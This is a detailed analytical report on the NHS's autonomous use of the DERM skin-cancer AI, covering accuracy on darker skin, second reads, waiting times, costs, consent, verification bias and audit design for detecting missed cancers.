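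*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors on 364 images. The dermatologists named the right condition 38% of the time, and the primary care doctors 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. AI advice made both groups more accurate but widened the accuracy gap between skin tones for the primary care doctors.

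The four-point difference is modest and may not apply to a second read. Most of the images in the experiment by Groh and colleagues showed rashes and other inflammatory-looking conditions, and the doctors had to name the disease. A second reader looks at a magnified picture of a single lesion, knows some of the patient's history, and only has to decide whether it is safe to discharge the patient, so they can refer a lesion even if they can't name it.

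British data on that decision are scarce. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2024), compared DERM with teledermatologists at Chelsea and Westminster, but only 25 of the 622 patients had skin types 4 to 6. The published second-read results don't give a separate overturn rate for dark skin. If readers find lesions on dark skin harder to judge, they might overturn more often to be safe, or they might miss more cancers, and nobody can tell which without separate figures.

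Suppose that DERM clears 30% of patients with dark skin, that its sensitivity for them is 87% (the pessimistic figure used earlier), and that readers catch 60% of its misses. If 0.4% of these patients have cancer, as in the national data for Black and Asian patients, readers would find one missed cancer in roughly every 1,000 reads. At the rate in DERM's own record, 27 cancers in 1,981 lesions, they would find one in about every 280. If DERM is as accurate on dark skin as on white skin, readers would find fewer.

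### When DERM and the reader miss the same cancers

A second opinion helps most when the two opinions go wrong on different cases. Let *a* be the share of cancers that DERM misses and *r* the share that the reader would miss if shown all of them. The share that both miss is

ar + ρ√(a(1 − a) × r(1 − r))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, and positive if DERM and the reader tend to miss the same cancers.

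The table applies this formula to 1,000 cancers on dark skin. DERM misses 130 of them, and the reader, working alone, would miss 150. The reader's 15% miss rate is invented.

| Correlation between errors | DERM's misses that the reader catches | Missed by both | Sensitivity of the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 110 of 130 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 74 of 130 | 56 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 38 of 130 | 92 | 91% |

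The reader is equally accurate in all three rows, yet the number of cancers that both DERM and the reader miss more than quadruples between the first and the last. In the last row, the reader catches only 29% of the cancers that DERM misses, fewer than someone would catch by overturning 36% of cases at random. Testing dermatologists on dark skin would therefore be useful, but the NHS also needs to know whether they recognise the particular cancers that DERM misses.

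DERM and the reader will probably make some of the same mistakes because they both use the same photograph. If it is out of focus or shows the wrong part of the lesion, both can be wrong. Both have also had little exposure to cancers on dark skin, and both may misjudge a melanoma with little pigment as harmless.

The few direct comparisons are inconclusive. In the study by Marsden and colleagues, the teledermatologists worked without seeing DERM's results. Eight patients had a melanoma. DERM and the teledermatologists each recognised seven and misidentified the same one, which DERM labelled benign and the teledermatologist thought was an injured angioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. If each had misidentified one of the eight at random, the chance of both misidentifying the same one would have been one in eight, so this may be a coincidence.

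The teledermatologists made the same wrong diagnosis as DERM but protected all eight patients by sending them for a biopsy or a specialist appointment. DERM would have sent these patients home if it had been used autonomously with the same settings. Those settings were less sensitive than the ones the NHS was using at the time.

A German study of Moleanalyzer Pro, another skin cancer AI, had a more encouraging result (Winkler and colleagues, 2023). Walton and colleagues report that the AI detected 81.6% of melanomas, dermatologists alone detected 84.2%, and dermatologists who saw the AI's results detected all of them. There were 38 melanomas, so the AI missed seven and the dermatologists six, apparently with no overlap. Independent errors would have produced about one shared miss. But these dermatologists saw the patients in person, and only about 1% of participants had type 5 or 6 skin.

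A hospital can reduce the overlap between DERM's opinion and the second reader's by giving the reader information that DERM does not use, such as the patient's history and the digital SLR pictures, which come from a different camera. Withholding those pictures from the second reader, as happened at Birmingham and West Suffolk, makes the two opinions more alike than they need to be.

### Staying alert when almost every case is harmless

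Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

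In the German study, the AI's answer could alert a dermatologist to a melanoma, which is one of the main benefits of seeing it. A second reader doesn't get this benefit because they see only cases that DERM has labelled benign, and that label can only reassure them.

Readers overturn 36% to 49% of cases, so they don't appear to trust DERM too much so far. The hospital dermatologists could see DERM's output when they made the final diagnosis, but Thomas and colleagues considered bias unlikely because doctors were generally sceptical of AI. That scepticism may fade as DERM becomes routine. There is also some evidence that DERM's labels affect decisions. One clinician told NICE that it was hard to tell patients they needed no treatment after DERM had labelled a lesion high risk, and thought that biopsies had probably increased as a result.

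The rarity of cancers is a separate problem, and it would exist even if readers distrusted the software. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Dermatologists, unlike the volunteers, are trained for their task, but fewer than one in 100 cases in a second reader's queue are cancers.

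Readers can't correct this through experience if they almost never see a missed cancer, and most would never learn whether they were good at the job. A hospital that assesses 10,000 patients would produce about 90 second reads for types 5 and 6. If readers find one cancer per 280 to 1,000 reads, the hospital would have to assess between 30,000 and 110,000 patients to find one.

### Blinded reading, test cases and tracking

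A clinic that receives all the images can hide DERM's labels until the dermatologist has recorded a decision. If DERM clears 30% of cases and catches 87% of cancers, mixing flagged and cleared cases also more than doubles the proportion of cancers in the queue, compared with reviewing cleared cases alone. Once the clinic reveals the label, the dermatologist should be free to refer a patient they had meant to discharge, but should need a second opinion to discharge one they had meant to refer.

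To blind a company reader, the platform would have to add flagged cases to the reader's queue, and the hospital or the company would have to pay for the extra reads.

A service can test its readers by adding photographs of known cancers to the queue without telling them which ones they are. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a reader refers 40 of 50 test cancers, the reader's true referral rate for such cancers is probably between 66% and 90%. This estimate is imprecise, but ordinary work would take decades to provide as much information. At Birmingham and West Suffolk, 96.7% of patients allowed the use of their data for research and education, so finding photographs should be feasible. The software must remove test cases before anyone sends out results.

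The best cases for testing the clinician's review are cancers that DERM labelled benign. The company's figures include 100 missed cancers across all skin types, though DERM may have given some of these a non-benign label and still referred them. Even those labelled benign are probably easier than average for a human to spot, because many are known only because a second reader spotted them. There are no such cases for skin types 5 and 6, since DERM flagged all 27 cancers on record. Testing readers on photographs of those 27 could show whether they recognise cancer on dark skin, but not whether they catch cancers that DERM misses.

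Each reader's overturn rate should be recorded over time, separately for types 5 and 6. If a reader normally overturns 36% of cases, chance alone would usually keep the rate between 29% and 43% in a batch of 200. A lower rate needs an explanation, because the reader may have learned which lesions are harmless or may have stopped looking carefully. Results on the test cases can help to show which, because a careless reader will refer fewer of the known cancers than before.

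A single hospital has too few reads to do this well for types 5 and 6. NHS England could combine the results from all trusts if each trust records the reader's first decision, whether the reader had seen DERM's label, and the final diagnosis.

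## What the review costs in delay, and who bears it

When DERM labels a mole benign on a patient with type 5 or 6 skin, the patient waits for a human reader to review the case, and may then wait for a hospital dermatologist, an appointment and a biopsy. People who do not have cancer do almost all of this extra waiting. For the few who do have cancer, the review is still the quicker route to a diagnosis, because without it they would have gone home undiagnosed.

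### Where the time goes

Skin type makes no difference to the wait for the photograph, and one respondent to NICE's consultation said DERM's analysis takes 10 seconds. The first extra wait is for a human reader, and at Birmingham and West Suffolk the company's readers took up to 48 hours. *Teledermatology and Teledermoscopy for Melanoma Care Pathways*, a 2025 systematic review, describes Swedish pilots in which specialists often gave an opinion within 24 hours on photographs GPs had taken.

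A hospital's own clinic could be slower because it has so few of these cases. An average trust would have about three a month, based on the figures worked out below. If a dermatologist read them in a batch every two weeks, patients would wait a week on average. A clinic that sorts its list by DERM's label would put these patients at the bottom, along with any cancer that DERM had missed. Reading the cases daily instead would add very little to the clinic's work.

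The review delays the patient by a few days if the reader agrees with DERM, but it can add weeks if the reader overturns DERM's decision. The systematic review cites a British service where patients waited a median of 14 days for a clinic appointment after a specialist had sorted the referrals by photograph, compared with 24 days without this step. One respondent told NICE that local patients could wait six weeks for an appointment, four more for surgery and ten for a biopsy result.

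At the overturn rates in the Unity Insights and University of Surrey evaluation, 64 of every 100 patients with a benign label would leave hospital care after the second read. Another 15 would leave after a hospital dermatologist reviewed their photographs. The other 21 would stay, some for treatment they want and others for an appointment or biopsy they do not need. These rates come from patients of all skin types, so the split may differ for patients with darker skin.

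The layout of a clinic can remove much of the wait. Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026) describes a dermatologist who works next door to the room where staff take the photographs and can cut out a suspicious mole immediately. Bradford designed this arrangement for lesions that DERM flags, but the same dermatologist could also do second reads while patients are still in the building.

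NICE, NHS England and Skin Analytics do not appear to have published turnaround times by skin type. Unity Insights and the University of Surrey told NICE that they could draw no conclusion about waiting times even for patients as a whole, because the hospitals' records had gaps and lacked detail from before DERM was introduced. In its evidence plan, NICE treats time to diagnosis or discharge as essential evidence but does not explicitly ask for waits to be compared between skin types. A hospital could make that comparison using the dates of each patient's photograph, second read and discharge letter.

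### Does routing harm care or experience?

A clinician at a hospital using DERM told NICE that sending patients with darker skin to teledermatology "does not negatively impact patient care or experience". NHS England made much the same claim about its dual pathway.

The claim is fair when compared with the service before DERM. A dermatologist would have looked at the photographs anyway, and the review seldom leads to an urgent appointment. Skin Analytics told NICE that, of nearly 3,000 patients at Chelsea and Westminster whose lesions DERM could not assess, 90% avoided an urgent face-to-face appointment after a teledermatology review.

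The claim is too strong when a patient with darker skin is compared with a white patient in the same clinic. The patient with darker skin gets the all-clear later and is more likely to have an appointment about a harmless mole. The clinician gave no figures on how these patients felt about this.

Some patients may well prefer the human check. NIHR ARC KSS reports that the second read reassured staff and patients in the four-site evaluation, and that 13% of surveyed patients were uncomfortable with AI helping to determine their diagnosis. But 67% saw the value of AI in getting an appointment sooner, and patients routed to human review get less of that benefit. The reassurance is also limited, because the second reader sees only photographs, and these patients can usually speak to a clinician only after the reader overturns the AI's decision.

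### Waiting times across whole hospitals

If autonomous discharge frees dermatologists' time, hospitals that adopt it might be expected to meet the 28-day standard more often. Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world effectiveness of artificial-intelligence-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, looked for this effect at 24 NHS trusts that had introduced an AI triage system, presumably DERM. They used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a change with what the earlier trend would have predicted. In its usual form, the model is

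Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂A + β₃(t − T)A

where Y is the percentage of patients who wait more than 28 days in month t, T is the month in which the AI starts, and A is 0 before that month and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ any immediate jump and β₃ any change in the trend. Suppose that 20% of patients were waiting too long when the AI started, and that the figure had been rising by half a point a month. Six months later it should have reached 23%. If it is 21%, the model credits the AI with a two-point improvement, even though the figure has gone up.

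Carson and colleagues then pooled the results from all 24 trusts in a meta-analysis and found no consistent improvement. Results ranged from clear benefit at some trusts to deterioration at others, and the researchers concluded that hospitals need local evaluations before AI triage spreads widely.

This is the best available evidence on waiting, but other changes at a trust could look like an effect of the AI. For example, a trust may have lost two dermatologists or opened a photography hub in the month it adopted DERM. Staff in the four-site evaluation could not say how much of their extra capacity came from DERM and how much from teledermatology.

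Comparison hospitals would help show how much of a change in waiting times is due to the review. *How do family doctors respond to reduced waiting times for cancer diagnosis* gives an example from bowel cancer. In trusts piloting faster diagnosis, the share of patients who waited longer than the two-week target fell from 4.78% to 2.65%, while in the comparison trusts it rose from 5.98% to 7.54%. The pilot trusts' figures alone suggest an improvement of 2.1 percentage points, but the comparison suggests 3.7. Skin cancer referrals were growing by 11% a year, according to Skin Analytics, so a trust that kept its waiting times steady may have done well.

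The data are also coarse. As *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* explains, each trust reports monthly how many patients a standard covered and how many of them waited too long. These totals don't show which patients DERM assessed, their skin types, or whether a clinician did a second read. Birmingham and West Suffolk were using DERM in 2021, but hospitals were first held to the 28-day standard in 2022/23, so early adopters have little or no record from before DERM for comparison.

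The standard may also fail to capture a benefit. A patient who gets the all-clear on day 2 instead of day 20 benefits a lot, but both waits meet the standard. Patients who wait more than 28 days are often waiting for a biopsy or its result, and DERM neither takes biopsies nor analyses them. A hospital might also use the freed time for routine patients, whom the standard does not cover.

Faster triage may not shorten the whole wait if patients are delayed at a later step. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays in which AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue on randomly chosen days. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without AI, and the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without. DERM could do better because it takes patients out of the queue instead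 of reordering them.

NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Supporting faster diagnosis in dermatology through AI* credits DERM with speeding up decisions and stabilising urgent care. Five of the region's six acute trusts were using DERM by April 2026. The paper describes the AI as playing a supporting role, so other changes presumably contributed too. The region could be right about its own hospitals even if Carson and colleagues found no consistent effect nationally.

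### Hours saved at two hospitals

Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented a study of 8,391 patients in Vienna in autumn 2026. It measured clinicians' time, not how long patients waited. According to HealthDay (2026), the AI labelled 37% of cases benign at one hospital site and 32% at the other, but after exclusions the sites discharged only 31% and 25% without a clinician's review. Teledermatologists discharged another 24% and 25%.

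Refusals could explain most of the gap of six or seven percentage points between benign labels and discharges. If the 14% of patients who did not consent to an autonomous decision were as likely as other patients to get a benign label, they would account for about five points. Routing patients with type 5 or 6 skin to a clinician would account for about one more.

Compared with face-to-face care, the estimated saving of 2,851 hours comes to about 20 minutes per patient, and the researchers put the gain in clinical capacity at 62%. The gain would be smaller compared with ordinary teledermatology, because reading photographs already takes less time than a clinic visit. In the earlier four-site evaluation, DERM reduced the time spent reviewing images by 42% compared with teledermatology alone.

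Patients on the autonomous pathway also had fewer routine follow-ups and biopsies. The routine follow-up rate was 12%, compared with 27% for standard teledermatology, and the biopsy rate was 26 to 29%, compared with 43% for face-to-face care. HealthDay doesn't mention random assignment, so differences between the patient groups may explain some of these results. A grant from La Roche-Posay, a L'Oréal skincare brand, partly funded the work.

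These results are compatible with those of Carson and colleagues, because a hospital can save thousands of hours and still miss the 28-day standard if it uses the hours elsewhere or if growing demand takes them up.

### What the review costs a trust

Unity Insights and the University of Surrey estimated the financial return from DERM compared with a face-to-face service. NIHR ARC KSS gives the ratios.

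| Service | Return per £1 with a second read | Return per £1 without one |
|---|---|---|
| DERM in hospital services | £1.70 | £2.00 |
| DERM in primary care | £1.10 | £1.00 |

The hospital ratios compare reviewing every benign result with reviewing none. If only 3.5% of patients have the review, the return should be about £1.99. NHS England's *Exploring the future* describes a later report that puts the return at up to £2.30.

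Teledermatology without AI scored higher than DERM, at £2.50, though the evaluators thought data from the best-performing sites had probably inflated this figure. A separate analysis that also counted effects on health found slightly better results without the second read at all four sites. The evaluators called that analysis broadly inconclusive. They had little data on harm from missed cancers or on patients' anxiety, the main things a second read might reduce.

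NHS England told NICE that DERM need not be cheaper than dermatologists to be worthwhile. There are not enough dermatologists to hire, and a trust that recruits one usually takes them from another trust. On that view, the main drawback of a second read is that it takes up a dermatologist's time.

The evaluators used an average of 4,320 urgent skin referrals a year per trust. If DERM can assess three-quarters of these patients and labels 30% of those benign, 972 patients a year at such a trust could leave without a clinician's review. The table compares reviewing all 972 with reviewing only the 3.5% who have type 5 or 6 skin. It applies the evaluation's overturn rates to both groups and assumes 5 minutes for each photograph review and 30 minutes of further care for each patient the hospital does not then discharge.

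| Per year | Review everyone | Review types 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Second reads | 972 | 34 |
| Overturned and sent to a hospital dermatologist | 350 | 12 |
| Not discharged after that | 206 | 7 |
| Clinicians' time | 213 hours | 7.5 hours |

Reviewing everyone would take about 53 four-hour clinical sessions a year, and reviewing only skin types 5 and 6 would take two. Both numbers rise if DERM clears more patients. In the evaluation, it cleared up to 54% at one hospital. At that rate, reviewing everyone would take 1,750 reads, and reviewing only types 5 and 6 would take 61.

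Reviewing everyone would use up a substantial part of the consultant time that trusts hope to save. Stanciuc reports that Skin Analytics expects the South East rollout to free 13,500 consultant hours a year, an average of 750 for each of the 18 trusts. Reviewing everyone would take more than a quarter of a trust's 750 hours, and reviewing only types 5 and 6 would take about 1%. Those trusts may be larger than average, in which case they would also spend more hours on review.

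The other 938 patients no longer get the second read that the 34 still get. At the evaluation's rate of about one cancer per 300 reads, a second reader would have found about three cancers a year among the 938, probably mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

### Who gets the freed appointments

Skin Analytics argues that freed appointments reduce inequality, but that depends on who gets them. According to figures the company gave NICE, about half of Black patients and two-fifths of Asian patients with skin cancer are diagnosed outside the urgent pathway, compared with a third of white patients. One clinician said routine waits could reach 12 months. The company also cites a 2007 study that linked a delay of two weeks or more in diagnosing melanoma to 20% lower five-year survival, though patients with long delays may also differ from others in ways besides the wait.

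The company compiled the figures by ethnicity itself from national cancer statistics. It cites a current table of urgent referrals and a 2015 Public Health England report on melanoma, so the figures may mix different years or cancers. NHS England supports the general point, reporting that as many as 48% of skin cancers may be found through the routine pathway, but it did not break this figure down by ethnicity. "Outside the urgent pathway" is also a broader category than "on a routine waiting list", because some patients are diagnosed after an emergency admission or in another clinic.

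The company's stage figures, which show that melanoma is diagnosed later in Black and Asian patients, cover a single year from March 2023. Few of these patients get melanoma, so the percentages could change a lot from year to year. If the year included only 40 Black patients, for example, a figure of around 79% diagnosed at an early stage would be compatible with a true share of about 65% to 90%. Even that range lies below the 94% or more reported for other groups, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap.

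The argument from freed appointments holds even if hospitals keep the second read, which takes only about 15 half-hour appointments a year in the example. But it depends on hospitals using the other freed appointments for routine patients, which neither NICE nor NHS England guidance requires. The evaluators estimated that DERM saves an average trust 2,600 dermatologist appointments a year. If each of the trust's 4,320 referrals would otherwise need one appointment, 1,720 still do. With referrals growing by 11% a year, that number would reach about 2,900 after five years, and the additional urgent patients would use almost half of the appointments saved.

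A trust under pressure to meet the 28-day standard has a strong reason to let this happen. A trust that wants the equality benefit could reserve a fixed number of freed appointments for suspicious lesions on the routine list, and publish how many it used and the ethnicity of the patients seen. Without targeting like this, Black and Asian patients would gain only in proportion to their share of a list that also includes people with psoriasis and eczema.

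Even then, the patients who gain and the patients who wait would mostly be different people. DERM benefits a Black patient who gets a routine appointment sooner, but that does not make up for the delay to another Black patient whose harmless mole needs a second read because the evidence is missing.

### Consent and the right to decline

NHS England recommends that hospitals inform patients and get their consent before DERM analyses their photographs, and it has written a template form and leaflets.

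Patients can choose a human assessment instead, and the share who do seems to depend heavily on the service. It was 14% at the two sites in the 8,391-patient study, but 0.05% at one trust. The wording of the question and the length of the wait for a human could both affect the share. A patient who would wait six weeks for a person has less of a choice than one who would wait a few days. One clinician told NICE that many patients arrived without fully understanding the pathway, despite good leaflets, and that staff needed extra time to explain it. NICE's guidance now calls for patients to have enough information about waiting times and accuracy to decide whether to accept the AI.

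Refusals can create more work than the skin-type rule. In the example trust, if 14% of patients refused, clinicians would read about 136 cases that DERM would otherwise have cleared. That is four times the 34 second reads for skin types 5 and 6.

A standard leaflet saying that the AI may discharge the patient would mislead someone with type 5 or 6 skin. Staff should tell these patients that a clinician will check a benign result because there is too little evidence on darker skin. They should explain how long the check usually takes, and that being asked to come to another appointment does not mean they have cancer. NICE also wants patients to understand that the NHS will collect data to fill the evidence gaps, and asks for plain language and translations.

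A patient with darker skin who refuses DERM still gets a dermatologist's opinion, so they lose little by refusing. But each refusal removes a case from the evidence on DERM's accuracy. The example trust would assess only about 113 patients with darker skin a year, and a refusal rate of 14% would remove 16 of them. The published consent rates do not distinguish between skin types, so it is unclear whether these patients, whose data the NHS most needs, refuse more often than others.

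## Following up the patients no clinician has seen

When a clinician reviews every benign label, each of DERM's decisions gets a second opinion. Autonomous use ends that review for most patients, though clinicians still check benign labels for people with type 5 or 6 skin. If DERM misses a cancer in anyone else, the hospital finds out only if the patient comes back or another service reports the diagnosis.

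### How a less accurate AI can look better

Verification bias arises when a test's own result affects who gets the reference standard. A lesion that DERM flags goes to a dermatologist and often to biopsy, while a lesion that it clears in an autonomous service gets no further examination. Most missed cancers therefore drop out of the calculation. If *s* is DERM's true sensitivity and *f* is the share of missed cancers that somebody later discovers,

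measured sensitivity = s / (s + f(1 − s))

The table applies this to 1,000 cancers, using invented figures. Second readers find 60% of the missed cancers, and only 10% are found without them.

| | Flagged | Missed | Misses discovered | Measured sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every benign label reviewed | 950 | 50 | 30 | 96.9% | 95% |
| Autonomous, same accuracy | 950 | 50 | 5 | 99.5% | 95% |
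| Autonomous, accuracy has fallen | 850 | 150 | 15 | 98.3% | 85% |

In the last row DERM misses three times as many cancers as in the first, yet its measured sensitivity is higher.

The number of discovered misses is a better warning than the percentage, because it triples when accuracy falls. But an average trust would discover too few to notice the increase. It would have about three missed cancers a year among some 940 autonomous discharges. If 10% of those missed cancers came to light, the trust would learn of one every three or four years, or about one a year after misses tripled.

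The same bias distorts comparisons between skin types. Patients with type 5 or 6 skin still get a second read, so their missed cancers are easier to find. If DERM's true sensitivity were 95% for everyone, its measured sensitivity would be 96.9% on dark skin and 99.5% on light skin. Anyone who compared those figures without correcting for the bias would conclude that DERM was worse on dark skin, and might prolong the review unnecessarily. A fair comparison needs a sample of lighter-skinned patients whose benign labels the same readers have checked.

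### The manufacturer's 2026 study

The company's latest surveillance study avoids the crudest form of this bias because a dermatologist gave every included lesion a second read. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues) covered 150,854 patients on 6 primary care and 25 hospital pathways between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, and 90,236 of them (77.5%) had a known outcome.

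| Type of lesion | Confirmed cases | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | not given | 98.1% | 97.1–98.8% |
| All melanoma, including melanoma in situ (confined to the top layer of skin) | 1,889 | 96.9% | 96.1–97.6% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 97.5–98.6% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 97.5–98.2% |
| Pre-malignant lesions | 2,651 | 94.6% | 93.7–95.4% |

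Based on these percentages, DERM missed about 217 of 9,643 cancers (59 melanomas, 44 squamous cell carcinomas and 114 basal cell carcinomas), so its overall sensitivity was about 97.7%.

The other 22.5% of lesions, about 26,000, had no known outcome. If cancer was as common among them as among the rest, they would include another 2,800 cancers. If DERM missed 10% of those, its overall sensitivity would fall to 96.0%. The missing outcomes could also have made DERM look worse than it is. Many of these lesions may have been flagged by DERM and still be awaiting a biopsy, and any that turned out to be cancer would count as correct detections. But some may be lesions that DERM labelled benign before a second reader overturned the label, and any cancer among those would count as a miss.

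All the authors are affiliated with Skin Analytics, though there is some independent support for the company's record-keeping. Unity Insights and the University of Surrey told NICE that their evaluation confirmed the performance figures in the company's quarterly reports, but that evaluation ended in April 2023, before the new study began. The authors also decided which lesions to include and what counted as a correct result. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the data, but NHS England could ask for the records and do so.

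HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that a related product, DERM+, recognised 93.7% of 126 melanomas in a study in which every lesion was biopsied. That is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 88% to 97%, so it doesn't contradict the larger study. The bias remains, because doctors had already found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. A melanoma that looked harmless to everyone would be in neither study.

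The company's design also depends on the review that autonomous use removes. In NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), the consultancy Edge Health analysed 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways, including 835 melanomas. DERM labelled 40 of the melanomas benign. Twenty-five were early forms (melanoma in situ or lentigo maligna), ten were superficial spreading melanomas, one was a nodular melanoma, and the report did not specify the other four. Dermatologists were reviewing the benign labels at the time. In an autonomous service, most of these patients would have gone home, and the hospital might not have heard of them for years.

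### Cancers missed at two trusts

In NICE's consultation, clinicians at two trusts reported the cancers they knew DERM had missed. Those at the East Anglian trust described earlier knew of four in almost 9,000 cases. Those at the other trust, which had assessed more than 12,000 patients since April 2022, knew of six: one melanoma in situ, two thin invasive melanomas, two squamous cell carcinomas and one rare cancer.

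The second list is probably incomplete. In the four-site evaluation, 8.2% of referred cases were cancer. If the rate was the same here and DERM assessed three-quarters of the 12,000 patients, it would have missed about 17 cancers at the sensitivity reported in the 2026 study. The list also contains no basal cell carcinomas, which made up about half of the misses in that study. Either the clinician left them out or they had not yet been found.

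The clinician compared the six with 18 missed or delayed diagnoses, including six invasive melanomas, that colleagues had noticed over eight months on pathways without AI. The comparison is anecdotal, as the clinician said, and lacks the patient numbers needed to calculate a rate. But it is a fair reminder that hospitals rarely count the diagnoses dermatologists miss.

Thomas and colleagues describe how the company investigates a missed cancer. Three dermatologists and an AI expert examine the photographs, the clinical details and the pathology report. They decide whether staff should have excluded the lesion, whether a technical fault occurred, whether the cancer looked unusual, or whether the AI was simply wrong. If the patient had gone home and later returned, the panel also judges whether the cancer was already there at the first visit. The company then records the case in a register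 and looks for patterns.

Whether the cancer was already present at the first visit matters most for the statistics, because a cancer that developed later does not count against DERM. This is hard to judge from an old photograph, and the company has an interest in the answer. NHS England wants dermatologists from the hospital concerned to take part. The panel could also judge the first photograph, mixed in with photographs of harmless lesions, before learning the later diagnosis.

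Skin Analytics also has a financial interest. According to NHS England's report, the company's insurance covers decisions the AI makes without human review, while the trust is liable for its own dermatologists' decisions.

### The letter and its advice

Photography staff do not tell patients DERM's result during the appointment. The patient and the GP later receive the result by letter, with advice on when to return. Each trust can adapt the letter's wording. For autonomous use, the company supplies the letter template or writes it with the trust.

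DERM can suggest the type of a benign lesion, but NHS England told NICE that many services had chosen not to include it, which left patients with little information about their condition. A patient who knows that DERM classified the lesion as a seborrhoeic keratosis can at least tell a GP if it starts to look different.

There is some evidence that patients come back. Edge Health found 24 lesions that patients had brought back after an assessment by DERM and discharge by a dermatologist. The patients returned after 16 months on average. Eleven of the lesions were cancers, of which one was a melanoma, four were squamous cell carcinomas and six were basal cell carcinomas. Some of the cancers had probably developed in the meantime, since seven of the 24 lesions had looked benign on a first biopsy and suspicious on a second.

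These cases don't show whether the letter prompted anyone to return. They also can't show how well the advice works, because the number of patients who had a growing cancer and didn't return is unknown. A dermatologist had reviewed all 24 patients as well, and people cleared by software alone may behave differently, with some perhaps taking "benign" as a permanent all-clear.

Advice to watch for changes probably works best for a fast-growing lesion on the face or forearm of someone who reads English well and can easily see a GP. It probably works less well for a mole on the back of someone who lives alone, or for a basal cell carcinoma that grows slowly over years. Letters also need to describe changes as they would look on the patient's skin, because a description of redness may not help someone with darker skin recognise a change.

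One hospital interviewed for NHS England's report planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they needed another assessment. This costs little and does not rely on the patient remembering the letter. But if patients typically return after 16 months, one text at six months is too early for many. A second text at 18 months would help, as would a phone call or letter for people who do not use text messages.

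### Tracing patients who return

A hospital can search its referrals for patients DERM has discharged, compare the sites of the old and new lesions, and check the final diagnosis. It should do this rather than wait for a clinician to recognise a returning patient.

The time limit for counting a return greatly affects how many missed cancers are counted. Thomas and colleagues counted a cancer as missed by the service if the patient returned within six months. No patient discharged under the two software versions they studied did so, and they reported a service sensitivity of 100% to date. They also described four earlier patients at Birmingham whose lesions were found to be cancer on a second visit. Only one of the four had returned within six months. A better method is to count every return, report how long it took, and let the panel judge the first visit.

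A search of one hospital's records will still miss patients who go to another trust, a private clinic or a plastic surgeon. Records can be a problem even within a hospital. Staff at one site told Edge Health that DERM was not fully integrated with their systems, and they wanted its photographs available if a patient returned.

The National Disease Registration Service, the national cancer registry for England, could fill much of this gap. NHS England could send it the NHS number of every patient DERM discharges, with the date and the site of the lesion. The registry would return records of any later skin cancer, wherever a doctor diagnosed it. Analysts would need to check whether each cancer was at the same site as the lesion, because a patient with a harmless mole on the arm can develop an unrelated melanoma on the leg.

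Linkage works less well for basal cell carcinomas, which registries tend to record less completely than melanomas. It is also slow. In July 2024, NHS England's report still relied on 2018 data for validated figures on how skin cancers came to be diagnosed. Linkage therefore cannot stop a failing AI in time, but years later it can show how many serious cancers the faster checks missed.

The results would be easier to interpret with a comparison group. If the registry also traced patients whom dermatologists had discharged from photographs, the NHS could compare the two rates among people of similar age and skin type. One hospital in NHS England's report had funding to study follow-up on both kinds of pathway.

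### Auditing a random sample

A random audit is the most direct remedy for verification bias. The hospital takes a random sample of the cases DERM labelled benign, and a clinician reviews them as they would have before autonomous use began. If the sample is one in ten, each missed cancer found in it represents ten among all the cases labelled benign.

In the last row of the earlier example, DERM missed 150 cancers. A one-in-ten audit would contain about 15 of them, and readers who catch 60% would find nine. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 90 missed cancers, so the estimated sensitivity would be 850 out of 940, or 90.4%. This estimate is still too high because readers also miss cancers, but it is much closer to the true 85% than the 98.3% the hospital would report without the audit.

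Edge Health designed a melanoma audit in which checking 660 lesions would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in negative predictive value from 99.8% to 99%. In its simulations, audits every three months took an average of 109 days to detect a larger fall, to 98%, and audits every six months took 280 days. The design is practical but catches only severe failures, because a fall from 99.8% to 99% means missed melanomas have become five times as common among the cleared lesions.

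Detecting a doubling takes far more cases. Suppose that 0.3% of discharged patients have a missed cancer, close to the rate at which second readers found them in the four-site evaluation, and that the rate rises to 0.6%. With the same statistical method,

h = 2 arcsin √0.006 − 2 arcsin √0.003 = 0.0455

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / h)² ≈ 3,800

Here *h* measures the difference between the two rates, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 2.5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. At the original rate, 3,800 discharges would contain about 11 missed cancers. If the rate doubled, they would contain about 23. The audit would raise the alarm at 19 or more. If readers noticed only 60% of the missed cancers, the audit would need about 6,300 discharges.

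An average trust would take four years to discharge 3,800 patients autonomously, so a useful audit has to combine discharges from several trusts. The 18 trusts in the South East rollout that Stanciuc describes could reach that number in a year if each audited 211 discharges, more than one in five. At five minutes per patient, reading the photographs would take each trust about 18 hours.

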